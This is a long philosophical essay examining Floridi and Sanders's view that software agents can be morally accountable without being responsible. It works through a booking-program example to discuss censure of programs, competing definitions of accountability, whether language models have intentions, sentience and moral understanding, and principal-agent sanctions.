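The booking firm could judge its program by the percentage of purchases that break a customer's instructions. If the firm tolerated up to 2%, the program might count as good even though it overspent by £40 on this traveller's ticket. The program would still be accountable for her ticket, because accountability concerns a particular action, regardless of whether the agent's overall record meets the threshold.

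### Correcting an agent without blaming it

If artificial agents can do good and evil, it makes sense to set standards for them. Floridi looks at the code of ethics that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, adopted for its members in 1992. He thinks almost all of its 16 principles could apply to software, including those about avoiding harm, being honest and respecting privacy. The exception is the duty to improve public understanding of computing, and he isn't sure we can reasonably expect this of every human engineer either.

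He also suggests ways of censuring an agent that breaks the standards. Each corresponds to something that societies do to people:

- **Modification.** People express disapproval of someone in order to change her behaviour, and then watch how she behaves. Engineers can monitor a program and alter it, which they would normally call maintenance.
- **Isolation.** Societies imprison people. Engineers can move a program to a part of the network that has no connection to the rest.
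- **Deletion.** Some states execute criminals. Engineers can delete a program without keeping a backup.

Floridi notes that antivirus software already does something very similar. When it detects an infected file, it can notify the user, repair the file, quarantine it or delete it.

Many copies of a program can exist at once, so software also raises a question that rarely arises for people. If one copy does something wrong, should we censure only that copy or the whole type? Floridi answers that if all the copies will behave identically, any reason for censuring one is a reason for censuring all of them. But copies that learn from experience may start to behave differently. If the booking program overspent because of an error in the model that every customer uses, the firm should correct every copy. If one copy had learned to overspend from a single customer's past purchases, the firm could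 correct only that copy.

Floridi compares deletion to capital punishment, but he does not think that changing a program punishes it. People who raise a river's banks to prevent a flood are not punishing the river. His forms of censure are meant to stop an agent from doing further harm, and they work whether or not the agent minds. He suggests that it may be time to set up agencies to police artificial agents, much as societies developed police forces and courts when human dealings became more complex.

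### What the view is supposed to achieve

Floridi expects some readers to accept his argument so far but ask what we gain by calling software a moral agent. His main answer is that people would no longer feel obliged to find a human to blame for every harm. Finding one can be difficult, he says, because teams write software together, under managers whose decisions may matter as much as the programmers'. They use components of uncertain quality from elsewhere, and other people maintain the result for years. Programs write some of the code, and separate programs can affect each other in ways nobody could have foreseen. Floridi concludes that we can't always find a person who is accountable for what software does, and that we can sometimes stop looking once we have identified the program.

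Although these difficulties show that it is often hard to find one person to blame, they don't show that nobody is to blame, because several people may each be responsible for part of what went wrong. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's own levels of abstraction to ask whether a program that rewrites its own code could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it.

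Another benefit is that we could act against a harmful agent before settling who was responsible. Floridi thinks we can reasonably correct an agent that is accountable but not responsible, though people sometimes reason that without responsibility there is no moral agent, and so nothing to correct. The booking firm could withdraw its program on the day the traveller complains, and work out afterwards whether an engineer had been careless. The firm could also do this without calling the program a moral agent, as it would with a faulty printer. The term is useful only if it helps to distinguish agents that adapt, and may therefore go wrong in new ways, from machines that simply break.

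Floridi also wants a vocabulary that covers people, animals, companies and software without assuming that only humans matter. It can also cover combinations of them, such as a driver with her car and its navigation system, or a tank with its computers and crew of four. He thinks more and more moral actions come from such systems, and that looking for a single human author makes those actions harder to understand.

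He also claims that his view would free the development of artificial agents from the limits of the traditional view. Floridi still holds people responsible for the new agents and environments they create, and he thinks this responsibility is growing quickly. This is relevant to the worry that companies would use his view to blame their products. On his view, the booking program can be accountable for the ticket while its developers are responsible for having built a program that loses track of a customer's limit.

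## Whether being the source of harm is enough for accountability

In Floridi's sense, the booking program is accountable for the traveller's £140 ticket because the purchase came from the program and was the sort of action that can do moral good or evil. The traveller would probably take "accountable" to mean something stronger, that the program owes her an answer. One can doubt that Floridi's two conditions are enough for accountability without deciding whether programs have minds.

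### Accountable to nobody

In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi mentions agents so indifferent to the world that they are at most accountable for what happens to it, and not responsible. His examples are Aristotle's unmoved mover, the changeless god that keeps the heavens turning, and Spinoza's *natura naturans*, nature considered as the active cause of everything. Neither could receive or reply to a complaint, so Floridi's definition of accountability has no place for a party to whom the agent answers, and he does not name one.

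Someone can be accountable for a harm without being its source. A minister answers to parliament for a clerk's mistake, and on Nissenbaum's view people can be accountable for what their software does. The source of a harm is often also the party who must answer for it, but only because we usually ask whoever did the thing to account for it.

It can also be hard to say who caused the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part. One operator was used to ignoring the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which did not concern patient safety. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any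 single person.

If the Therac-25's software followed fixed rules, the machine was not adaptable, so by Floridi's criteria it was not an agent and could not be accountable. A newer machine that adjusted its own settings after each treatment might meet all three criteria, and would then be accountable. But if it overdosed six patients because of the same poor testing and confusing messages, the patients would have suffered the same harm, and the same engineers, managers and operators would have to explain their actions. Floridi's distinction doesn't help the patients find out who owes them an account, though it may help engineers predict how the newer machine could go wrong next.

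### Two readings of the claim

Lechterman attributes a stronger view to Floridi and Sanders. In his summary, they hold that artificial agents can be accountable in the sense of being subject to demands for justification or to sanctions, and that people can sanction an AI system by modifying or deleting it. On this reading, accountability still involves a relation, because somebody has to make the demand or impose the sanction.

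Parts of Floridi's 2013 book support Lechterman. Floridi asks who is "to be held morally accountable" for unacceptable behaviour, which suggests that someone holds the agent accountable. He also observes that people hold some animals accountable, and punish or kill them if they err. But his definition of accountability mentions only being the source of a morally qualifiable action. He treats censure as something people may do about an agent that is already accountable, and he denies that correcting a program punishes it. The source reading fits Floridi's definition better, though Lechterman's fits some of Floridi's later uses of the word.

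If accountability just means being the source of harm, the 2004 claim is hard to deny. It is then only the claim that a program can act, adapt and do moral good or evil without the intentional states that responsibility requires. Someone who denies that programs can be accountable could accept this, because she means something else by "accountable". On this reading, the claim doesn't entitle the traveller to an explanation.

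On Lechterman's reading, the claim would matter much more to her and would need more support than Floridi and Sanders give it. Anyone can demand a justification from a parking machine, so being open to the demand must include some ability to respond. A program's interactivity, autonomy and adaptability do not show that it can offer reasons. The hospital camera trained on H and W never records anyone asking either of them a question. If openness to sanctions is enough by itself, the claim depends on whether modifying or deleting a program is a sanction or only a repair.

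Lechterman's example of a noisy neighbour suggests how the two readings are related. To hold someone accountable for the noise, we determine where it is coming from, assess whether anyone has done wrong, and then apply a sanction or demand redress. Floridi's definition covers the first step. An inquiry usually has to start with that step, but completing it does not make anyone answer for the noise.

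A company might benefit if its customers confused the two readings. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, point to a possible incentive to convince the public that AI models are "agentic", because this can shift accountability and blame from companies and developers to opaque neural networks. Floridi does not conclude that responsibility shifts in this way, since he holds people responsible for the agents they create. But a booking firm could tell the traveller that its program was accountable, which would be true in his sense, and leave her thinking she had no right to question the firm.

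### What the user sees and what the designer sees

Floridi's verdict also depends on the level of abstraction, because a program cannot be accountable at a level where it is not an agent. In *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) use levels of abstraction to argue against Floridi and Sanders, comparing what a user of an artificial agent observes with what its designer observes.

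Grodzinsky and colleagues treat the agent as controlled by a table, roughly a list of what it will do in each situation. The table may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. If the booking program had an unmodifiable table, the traveller might not be able to tell it from a human assistant, but its designer could see that every response was already in the table. They conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour.

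Floridi could agree that this program is not adaptable at the designer's level, since he says the same of Menace, the matchbox machine. The two sides disagree about whether the designer's level should decide the question. But Grodzinsky and colleagues also consider an agent with a fully modifiable table. They argue that its designer would still have strong moral responsibility, even though the agent can learn, has a kind of intentionality and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

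This second conclusion is consistent with the claim that the agent is accountable, because in Floridi's sense a program can be accountable while its designer is responsible. It is harder to reconcile with Floridi's view of the chess computer Deep Blue. He thinks its programmers were only indirectly responsible for its win, because it had learnt from so many games that they could not explain its play in chess terms. But a designer who lets a program rewrite its own table has still made a decision, and others can ask her to defend it even if she could not have predicted any of the program's moves.

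If accountability varies with the level, a successful investigation could remove the accountable party. The booking program would be accountable when the traveller complained, but not once an engineer had understood its code. Ordinary accountability also varies with who is asking, but it depends on what they are entitled to know rather than on how much they already know. An accountant, for example, owes an account to his client and not to a stranger because the client is entitled to know more.

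### Ranking levels by their purpose

Floridi argues that his method doesn't allow just any verdict, because people can compare and rank levels of abstraction. They do so mainly by purpose, but also by how informative, coherent or explanatory the levels are. He calls this relationism, as opposed to relativism.

Floridi denies that choosing a level of abstraction makes the result subjective. Chemists choose to look at water's composition, but that choice isn't what makes water H2O. Some critics object that a program might be moral and autonomous at a level of abstraction without being so in the full sense. Floridi answers that they should propose a better level, and not explain autonomous agency through even more obscure ideas, such as freedom and intentionality.

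A critic can take up this challenge without mentioning either idea. The engineer's level is better than the traveller's for repairing the booking program, because it includes the price limit that the program lost. The traveller's level may be enough for finding out which of two programs on her phone bought the ticket. But neither level is enough for deciding who owes her an account. For that, the observables would have to include who gave the task to whom, who may ask questions about it, and whether the party they ask can respond. Floridi's level for moral agents leaves these out, so by his own test it suits tracing a harm better than deciding who must answer for it.

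*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) objects more broadly that no level of abstraction is natural. Floridi does sometimes call levels natural, for instance when he says there are natural levels at which dictation software that learns a user's voice is an agent. He could probably drop the word and rely on purpose alone. He would find it harder to answer the chapter's other objection, that the level for moral agents is too artificial and too simple to characterise morality, because a level is a bad one if it leaves out something essential to its purpose.

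The 2012 chapter also finds difficulties in the three criteria and systematically sets out how they relate, which Floridi's own text leaves unclear. He says that if an agent's rules are part of its internal state and an observer can see them there, adaptability may follow from the other two criteria. A few pages later, he says that a program is not adaptive if an observer can see that its rule is a consequence of its state, which is why Menace stops being an agent once we look inside the boxes.

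These remarks seem to give opposite answers about a language model, whose behaviour depends on internal numbers that training changes. An engineer who can see those numbers could use the first remark to argue that the model is adaptable and the second to argue that it is not. Whether the model could be accountable would then depend on this technical question, which has no obvious bearing on whether anyone deserves an explanation.

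### Watson and the order of the concepts

Floridi holds that anyone who is morally responsible for something is also accountable for it. Gary Watson, whose 1996 article *Two Faces of Responsibility* introduced a distinction that many philosophers now use, seems to hold the converse. As Lechterman presents his view, anyone who is accountable for something is also responsible for it. If both men were right and meant the same things by the two words, the same agents would always be both responsible and accountable, and Floridi could no longer say that a rescue dog or a program is accountable without being responsible.

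Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, explains Watson's distinction between two faces of responsibility, attributability and accountability. An action is attributable to someone if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable for it if others can fairly apply sanctions or benefits to her for it. *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011) describes the same contrast as one between being responsible and holding someone responsible.

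Calling this a different order of the concepts is slightly misleading. *Two faces of responsibility for beliefs* points out that Watson identified two kinds of responsibility, although later writers treated them as competing theories. A blog post on The Fourth Heaven (2008) cites his remark that accountability is only part of what we mean by responsibility, and may not be the most important part. So for Watson, accountability is one form of responsibility rather than a later stage, and something that is not responsible in any way cannot be accountable.

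Suppose a man whose moral faculties have been blunted by long trauma deliberately burns down a neighbour's barn. On Watson's view, the fire may be attributable to him, but he is not fully accountable if the full penalty would be unfair. Floridi would call him accountable because he was the source of the fire, and probably responsible as well, because he meant to start it. Both would agree that he lit the fire intentionally and that the full penalty would be too harsh. They would still disagree about whether he is fully accountable, because Floridi bases accountability on where the fire came from and Watson bases it on what others may fairly do to the man.

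Floridi's accountability is closer to Watson's attributability than to Watson's accountability, since the first two both connect an action to its agent. Even allowing for this difference in vocabulary, Watson and Floridi probably disagree about what makes an agent open to moral appraisal. In another passage that The Fourth Heaven quotes, Watson says that appraising someone's conduct in this way means appraising her "as an adopter of ends". If a spam filter that deletes a job offer has adopted no ends, it can't be appraised in this way. Floridi thinks we can still judge the filter as morally good or bad by how many messages it gets wrong.

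Floridi's and Watson's accounts of accountability also differ over praise. Floridi's sense covers good outcomes as well as harm, so it applies to a dog that saves a life and to a program that ruins one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, philosophers have written far more about blame than about praise, perhaps because they often take blameworthiness, but not praiseworthiness, to involve liability to sanction. A theory like Watson's, which treats accountability as a matter of fair sanctions, will naturally concentrate on wrongdoing.

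Watson's theory also includes the party to whom someone is responsible, which Floridi's definition omits. Macnamara's *Holding others responsible* cites Watson's description of responsibility as "a triadic relationship", in which someone is responsible to others for something. So even what Watson calls responsibility is closer to the relation between the traveller and her assistant than what Floridi calls accountability is.

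### Floridi's later definition

Floridi himself later adopted a definition that includes this relation. In the 2023 paper that he wrote with Claudio Novelli and Mariarosaria Taddeo, accountability is at its core an obligation to inform an authority about one's conduct and to justify it. Novelli and colleagues call this answerability, and they think it has three necessary conditions:

- **Authority recognition:** the principal gives the agent authority to serve her interests, and the agent recognises that it will have to answer for how it serves them.
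- **Interrogation:** the agent is exposed to the forum's scrutiny.
- **Limitation of power:** the forum can monitor and evaluate what the agent does, so the agent cannot use its power arbitrarily.

The castaway who destroyed the rare bird's nest meets none of these conditions, though he was accountable by the earlier definition. The booking program meets some of them, because the traveller gave it a task, can question it about the ticket, and can see what it spent and cancel her card. It is much less clear whether the program recognises her authority. Novelli and colleagues also describe the accountable agent as accepting blame or praise, and a program could print an apology without accepting blame.

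Their list of accountable agents in AI includes designers, data experts, testers, managers, development firms and shareholders, but no AI systems. In one of their examples, a bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans is accountable to a customer if discriminatory data affected her credit assessment. She can request an explanation and may get the decision revised.

In their 2023 paper, Novelli and colleagues use "accidents" to mean unintended events caused by an AI system's autonomous agency rather than by its programmers' inputs. By the 2004 definition, these should be the clearest cases of an accountable program. But Novelli and colleagues consider sharing liability for them among developers and producers, or managing it through insurance. They do sometimes refer to "accountable" AI systems, and even to accountability as a virtue such systems must acquire, but they use the word as praise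 for a system whose makers have built it to meet certain standards and clearly divided their own duties.

The relation between accountability and responsibility has changed too. In Floridi's earlier work, accountability is necessary for moral responsibility. In the 2023 paper, someone can be morally responsible without being accountable to anyone in particular, because responsibility may involve only her own judgement of what she did. Both works allow accountability without responsibility, but for different reasons. On the earlier account, a dog is accountable but not responsible because it lacks the right intentional states. On the later one, a company may be accountable but not morally responsible because the law makes it answer for harm that was not its fault.

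A defender of the 2004 claim could appeal to what Novelli and colleagues say about incomplete forms of accountability. They list four goals that accountability can serve: compliance with standards, reporting, oversight and enforcement. They call an arrangement that lacks one of these a surrogate, rather than denying that it is accountability at all. Perhaps deleting a harmful program is a surrogate that consists only of enforcement. This would fit Lechterman's reading, but it wouldn't save the source definition, because enforcement also requires someone entitled to carry it out.

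### Agents without intelligence

Floridi still holds that something can act without a mind. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) says that language models work statistically on the formal structure of texts to do what people do by working with their meaning. Van Lier, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, quotes Floridi's view that we have separated the ability to act "from the need to be intelligent, understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything". *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, presents AI as a radically new kind of agency that solves problems and has significant consequences without any understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

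This is close to the "mind-less morality" of 2004, but it makes the 2023 definition of accountability harder for a program to satisfy. A program that understands nothing can hardly recognise the traveller's authority over it. Without genuine reasoning, it also can't justify spending £140, although it can produce a sentence that looks like a justification. If Floridi is right about AI on both points, present AI systems are agents that can do good and evil, and other parties have to answer for what those systems do. Someone who thinks language models understand and reason could accept the 2023 definition and reach a different conclusion.

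The 2004 claim therefore holds as an account of where good and evil come from, but not of who has to answer for them. Floridi could defend both definitions by saying that tracing a harm and governing a technology are different purposes, each needing its own level of abstraction. This would be consistent with his method, but it would also be a good reason to use two different words, since a customer who reads that a program is "accountable" cannot tell which purpose the writer had in mind.

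## Whether artificial agents lack intentions, and whether it matters

Floridi and Sanders think that the booking program was the source of the £140 ticket but was not morally responsible for it, because it lacked the right intentional states. An intentional state is a mental state that is about something, such as the traveller's belief that her meeting starts at ten, her wish to arrive early, or her intention to catch the 7:15. Their argument has two premises:

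1. An agent can be morally responsible only if it has the right intentional states.
2. Artificial agents have no such states.

The second premise is easy to accept about a spam filter but harder about a program that makes plans. Suppose the booking firm brings in a newer program, and the traveller again asks for a refundable ticket under £100. The program lists the steps it will take and begins to search. It finds that refundable tickets on the direct train cost £120, so it revises its plan and looks for a route with one change. It then buys a refundable ticket for £88 and puts the times in her calendar. Whether it intended to stay within her limit depends on what an intention is.

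### Intentions as parts of a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains intentions by their role in planning. A woman may want to visit Denmark next summer but also want to stay at home and save money. Once she intends to go, she has settled the question. She looks for flights, turns down work for the same week, and does not normally reconsider unless something changes. On this view, an intention is whatever settles and guides an agent's conduct in this way, so a machine could have one.

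According to *Agents and Philosophy*, part of an online survey of language-model agents, Bratman's theory inspired a design that Rao and Georgeff described in 1995, in which a program's "intentions" are commitments to pursue particular plans. But a programmer can call a list of pending tasks "intentions" even if the list doesn't do everything Bratman says intentions do. Language models pose a different problem because nobody wrote intentions into them, so researchers have to look inside them for something that functions the same way.

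On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, lists five typical features of intentions. They direct behaviour instead of describing the world, can concern the distant future, can be vague or detailed, commit a person to one option, and shape further planning.

Williams compares these features with two discoveries about language models. If a model reads "rich, poor, young, old" and then "up", it can continue with "down". Eric Todd and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that helps produce this behaviour. When they inserted the pattern into a model that had been given only the word "common", the model answered "rare". In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude completes a rhyming couplet. The first line was about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and Claude's second line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit.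 A pattern representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began the second line. The pattern made Claude more likely to end the line with "rabbit" and influenced the words leading up to it.

Williams thinks these patterns differ most from human intentions in lacking commitment. Patterns for other rhymes, such as "habit", were active alongside the one for "rabbit" and also influenced the line. A model gives each possible next word a probability and picks one partly at random, so it might end the same poem differently on another attempt. Williams also asks whether the patterns' function is to direct behaviour, just as the heart's function is to pump blood because doing so helped earlier animals survive. If training rewarded a model only for predicting text that people had written, its ability to steer its own writing may be a side effect. This doubt is weaker for models that were also trained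 based on the results of their own writing.

On PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Williams describes the result as mixed. He and his colleagues are more positive in a paper about AI art, where they find evidence that some generative models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art.

A program that writes down its plan may come closer to commitment than a model completing a couplet. Once the booking program has written "try a route with one change", it reads that line before each later step and stops considering direct trains. Ward (2026) argues that representations that direct behaviour help to explain how a system achieves a particular outcome when conditions vary, and the program found a ticket within the limit when its original plan failed. But a program's commitment lasts only while it remains in the text the program is working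 from. The older program overspent because the traveller's limit dropped out of that text. A human assistant might also forget the limit, and we would say he had intended to keep to it until he forgot.

A plan also needs some representation of the circumstances it deals with. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) argues that language models have such representations. One example is a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. The researchers could still tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

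*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that looking inside a model, without evidence from its behaviour, is too fragile a way to identify its beliefs or intentions.

### Intentions as patterns in behaviour

Daniel Dennett's theory starts from behaviour. We can predict what a toaster will do if we know what its makers designed it to do. Most people cannot predict a chess program's moves this way, but they can do quite well by assuming it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance.

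Some people regard the intentional stance as a useful fiction. Interpretationists think that to have intentions is to be open to this kind of explanation. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that, on this theory, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The theory allows very simple creatures to have such states, and it doesn't require consciousness. Lederman and Mahowald point out that it could explain how language models use new names to refer to new things, which is puzzling if they only pass on what people have already written.

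By this test, there is a good case that the newer booking program has intentions. If we assume that it intends to find a refundable ticket for less than £100, we can predict that it will give up the direct train rather than exceed the limit, and that it will keep searching if the £88 ticket sells out. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about coding agents, which divide a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails.

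The intentional stance works less well for the older program. Anyone who assumed it intended to spend less than £100 would have predicted wrongly, and the engineer found a better explanation for the purchase in the loss of the limit. One mistake doesn't show that a program has no intentions. But if a program lost its instructions often enough, attributing intentions to it would no longer help anyone predict what it did.

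Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious problem for attributing intentions to a language model. A small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to say what goal it is pursuing. They consider two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. The other is that the model always has the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursues it differently in different conversations. If the first reply is right, a traveller who complains in a new conversation is not talking to the agent that bought her ticket.

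They also worry that training gives models a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of goals, and conclude that the question is still open. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that researchers have no established method for attributing goals to such systems. It describes an agent finding its way across a grid with obstacles. The agent did worse as the task got harder, but changes that left the difficulty the same had little effect on its performance, as one would expect if it was trying to reach its destination.

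Investigators already attribute motives to AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation in which METR, which evaluates AI systems, inferred agents' motives from their records. An interpretationist would accept such motives as real if they explained the agents' behaviour better than the alternatives did.

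### Intentions as conscious states

Neither Bratman nor Dennett requires an intention to feel like anything, but some other philosophers do. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, cites Friedman and Kahn's claim that intentionality requires the experience of psychological states. If they are right, the booking program did not intend to stay within the limit unless it was conscious. Its written plan and consistent behaviour would not be enough to show that it had this intention, because an unconscious machine could have both. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes attributions of beliefs and desires to language models seriously, but recommends greater caution about attributing consciousness to them.

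Requiring intentions to be conscious would rule out many that people ordinarily have. A woman who intends to retire at 65 still intends to while she is asleep or thinking about lunch. A defender of the requirement could say that her intention counts because she can bring it to mind. But then an intention need not be conscious at the time, and the defender has to explain why a plan that a program can retrieve and act on does not count as an intention too.

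Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about these models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Disputes about intentions have the same source. Experiments can show how reliably a program keeps to its plans, but not whether keeping to a plan without feeling anything counts as intending. Floridi and Sanders's second premise was a safe assumption about most software in 2004. For current agents, it holds only if intentions require consciousness and the agents lack it, or if the agents are too unstable to have intentions.

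### Whether responsibility requires intentions

People are often responsible for harm they did not intend. Suppose a man parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake, and his car rolls through a neighbour's wall. He did not intend to damage the wall, but he knew he was on a hill and took too little care. So the first premise can't require an agent to intend everything it is responsible for. It is more plausible if "the right intentional states" include beliefs about what one is doing and attitudes towards other people's interests.

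Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, defend this kind of requirement by distinguishing action from mere behaviour. If someone drinks a glass of milk, we explain it by her belief that milk will quench her thirst or her worry about dehydration. The two authors think a hiring program only behaves, even if it changes people's lives and adapts to new information, because no mental states of its own produce what it does. Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, similarly counts dogs as agents because they do things, but says a tree that grows leaves has not performed an act.

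Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri reject Floridi's suggestion that mental states are irrelevant because they are hard to observe. Other people's pain is hard to observe too, and it still matters to our moral judgements. But this argument doesn't show that programs have no mental states.

They also deny that their view simply favours human beings, since it excludes infants and people with advanced dementia and, they think, follows from what an action is. They accept that software can have an important moral role without being a moral agent, for example by removing racial discrimination from loan decisions. An interpretationist could agree with all this and still maintain that a program acts, provided that beliefs and desires best explain what it does.

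Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, challenges the first premise on more practical grounds. He suggests there may be good reasons to hold computers responsible even if they are not moral agents, for instance because people cannot always trace what a machine does back to human actions. But such reasons would only justify treating a computer as responsible, without showing that it deserved blame.

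Intentional states are therefore probably necessary for moral responsibility, but they are not enough. The two-year-old who dropped her father's phone into a pond may have intended to make a splash without being morally responsible for it. Even if a program had intentions, we would still have to ask what the child lacks and whether the program lacks it too.

### Feeling and moral understanding

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a moral agent must be sentient, which means at least being able to feel pleasure and pain. She imagines a creature that acts just like a human moral agent, giving to charity or betraying its friends, but feels nothing. When someone tells it to get off their foot because it hurts, it moves. Véliz doubts that it is responding to that reason, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, she thinks that someone's aching arms would give a human a reason to offer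 to carry their shopping, but would only trigger an instruction in a robot.

In Véliz's view, people can sympathise with pain they have not felt themselves, as someone who has never given birth can with a woman in labour. But for a being that felt nothing, values would only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers to show their importance. A designer might substitute a rule against making people cry for one against hurting them, and then have to add an exception for vaccinating children. Véliz thinks such a robot would still go wrong in situations that its rules did not cover.

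She therefore rejects Floridi and Sanders's separation of accountability from responsibility. She argues that anyone who identifies something as a moral agent is already treating it as a possible target of praise or blame. She also thinks that blaming software would encourage its designers to be reckless.

Psychopaths seem to be a problem for Véliz, because they can feel pain, yet she accepts that they are not full moral agents. She replies that sentience is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. Moral emotions such as guilt may also be necessary, and a being that felt nothing could not have them. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate pain better tend to be more callous.

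Himma also requires more than the ability to act. He regards people, but not dogs, as rational agents because only people can deliberate on reasons. Semler cites him for the claim that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, but she disagrees. According to the research group MINT's summary of her article, she argues that an unconscious being could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality.

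Véliz's argument is most convincing about cruelty, where the pain makes the action wrong. To understand what was wrong with spending £140, a program would have to grasp that the money belonged to the traveller and that she had set a limit. It isn't obvious that this requires ever having been in pain. Véliz could answer that the program still wouldn't care about the traveller's money. She thinks caring involves feeling, but an opponent could say it only requires a stable tendency to give weight to the traveller's interests.

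One of Véliz's factual claims is also out of date. She wrote in 2021 that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it differently. A traveller can now tell a booking program that she has a bad knee, and it may look for a route with fewer changes. Véliz could still deny that the knee was the program's reason, but she can no longer support this by saying that the program ignores reasons. More of her argument therefore rests on the program's lack of feeling.

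### Grasping what a situation means

Stahl thinks moral agents must understand meaning, and that the computers of 2004 processed data without understanding it. He imagines pushing an old lady off the pavement into the road. We can't judge the push without knowing whether a reckless skater was coming, she had asked to be pushed, or he wanted a lorry to hit her. Any situation includes countless other facts, and Stahl argues that no algorithm can determine in advance which of them matter. People can tell because they share the situation with others and have learned what it means.

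Stahl considered a Moral Turing Test, which Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000. A machine passes if people who discuss morality with both it and a human cannot identify the machine more often than chance. Stahl thought a computer was unlikely to pass any time soon, but he did not rule it out in principle. He suggested that a machine might come to grasp meaning if it had a body, could learn, and took part in conversations as an equal.

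Language models have made much of this argument out of date. They can discuss the old lady fluently and ask whether there was a skater. Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons to think that such models do more than imitate text. Representing some physics would help a model predict the next word in a physics textbook, and many models now process images too. Google's PaLM-E could pick up a bag of crisps with a robotic arm when asked.

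Others doubt that these systems mean anything by what they write. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* bases this doubt on the claim that meaningful language requires intentions. If that is the right test, whether a language model can meet Stahl's demand for meaning depends on what an intention is, and an interpretationist will be more willing than Friedman and Kahn to say that it can.

The older booking program misunderstood a word when it took a "flexible" fare to be refundable, but a new clerk could have made the same mistake. If the program kept making the mistake after someone had explained the difference, that would be better evidence that it did not grasp the word.

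### Goals that other people chose

Even if a program had intentions and understood them, one might object that they were not its own, because other people had chosen its goals. Goldstein and Levinstein note that an agent's apparent desires depend on its user's instructions. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri cite Misselhorn's view that an action must originate within the agent, not just in events outside it.

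In its simplest form, this objection would rule out human agents too. The traveller's assistant also buys a ticket because she asked him to, and he still intends to buy it. But he chose to take the job and could refuse an errand. The firm built the program to accept its customers' errands, and if the program refuses some, its developers probably trained it to do that too.

Véliz argues that an agent owns a goal if it can endorse it, wherever the goal came from. She accepts that people do not choose their genes or upbringing, and says that the problem with algorithms is not that people program them. A person brought up to be religious may feel dissatisfied and change the course of her life, but an algorithm has no feelings that could lead it to question its goals.

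A program might meet part of this test if it could criticise its instructions and give up a goal for reasons it could state. But its developer could train it to endorse whatever goals it had, and this would hardly make the goals its own. Suppose kidnappers secretly alter a man's brain so that he wants to rob a bank and approves of that desire. He intends to rob the bank, but many people would blame the kidnappers more than him.

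So the objection from design is a reason not to blame a program, even if the program has intentions. The objection has less force against agent-accountability, because acting for a principal means pursuing goals that she has set. The traveller would have more reason to complain if the program had bought the £140 ticket to pursue a goal of its own.

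## Sanctions: what it takes to penalise an agent

If the traveller's human assistant buys the wrong ticket, the traveller can take the loss out of his pay or fire him, and he will mind either way. Writers such as Fearon and Bovens think that people are accountable only if they could face some penalty like this. It is less clear what penalty the traveller could impose that a booking program would have any reason to avoid.

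### Penalties when the principal cannot see effort

Economists study penalties with the principal-agent model. The principal wants her agent to be careful, but that takes effort, and she can't see whether he made it. She sees only the outcome, which is an imperfect guide because it also depends on luck. So she ties his pay to the outcome and tries to set terms that make him better off being careful.

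Ferejohn thinks this model captures some aspects of accountability. In the model, the principal's right to hold the agent to account consists of the rewards and punishments she can impose on him. Law and morality may limit these. Citizens can vote an official out of office, for example, but they can't demand kickbacks from him.

Suppose that checking a fare properly costs the assistant £10 worth of his time. If he checks, the chance that he buys a wrong ticket is 0.1, and if he doesn't, it is 0.5. The traveller charges him a penalty of F pounds for each wrong ticket. On average, a ticket then costs him:

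- 10 + 0.1F if he takes care
- 0.5F if he does not

Care is worth his while if 0.4F is at least 10, so F must be at least £25.

| Penalty for a wrong ticket | Average cost with care | Average cost without care |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | £11 | £5 |
| £20 | £12 | £10 |
| £25 | £12.50 | £12.50 |
| £40 | £14 | £20 |

Having to repay the £40 he overspent would therefore give the assistant enough reason to check. But if the traveller traces only half of the assistant's mistakes, the assistant's chance of paying is 0.25 if he doesn't check and 0.05 if he does, so F must be at least £50. Repaying £40 is no longer enough, because not checking saves him £10 and raises his expected penalty by only £8.

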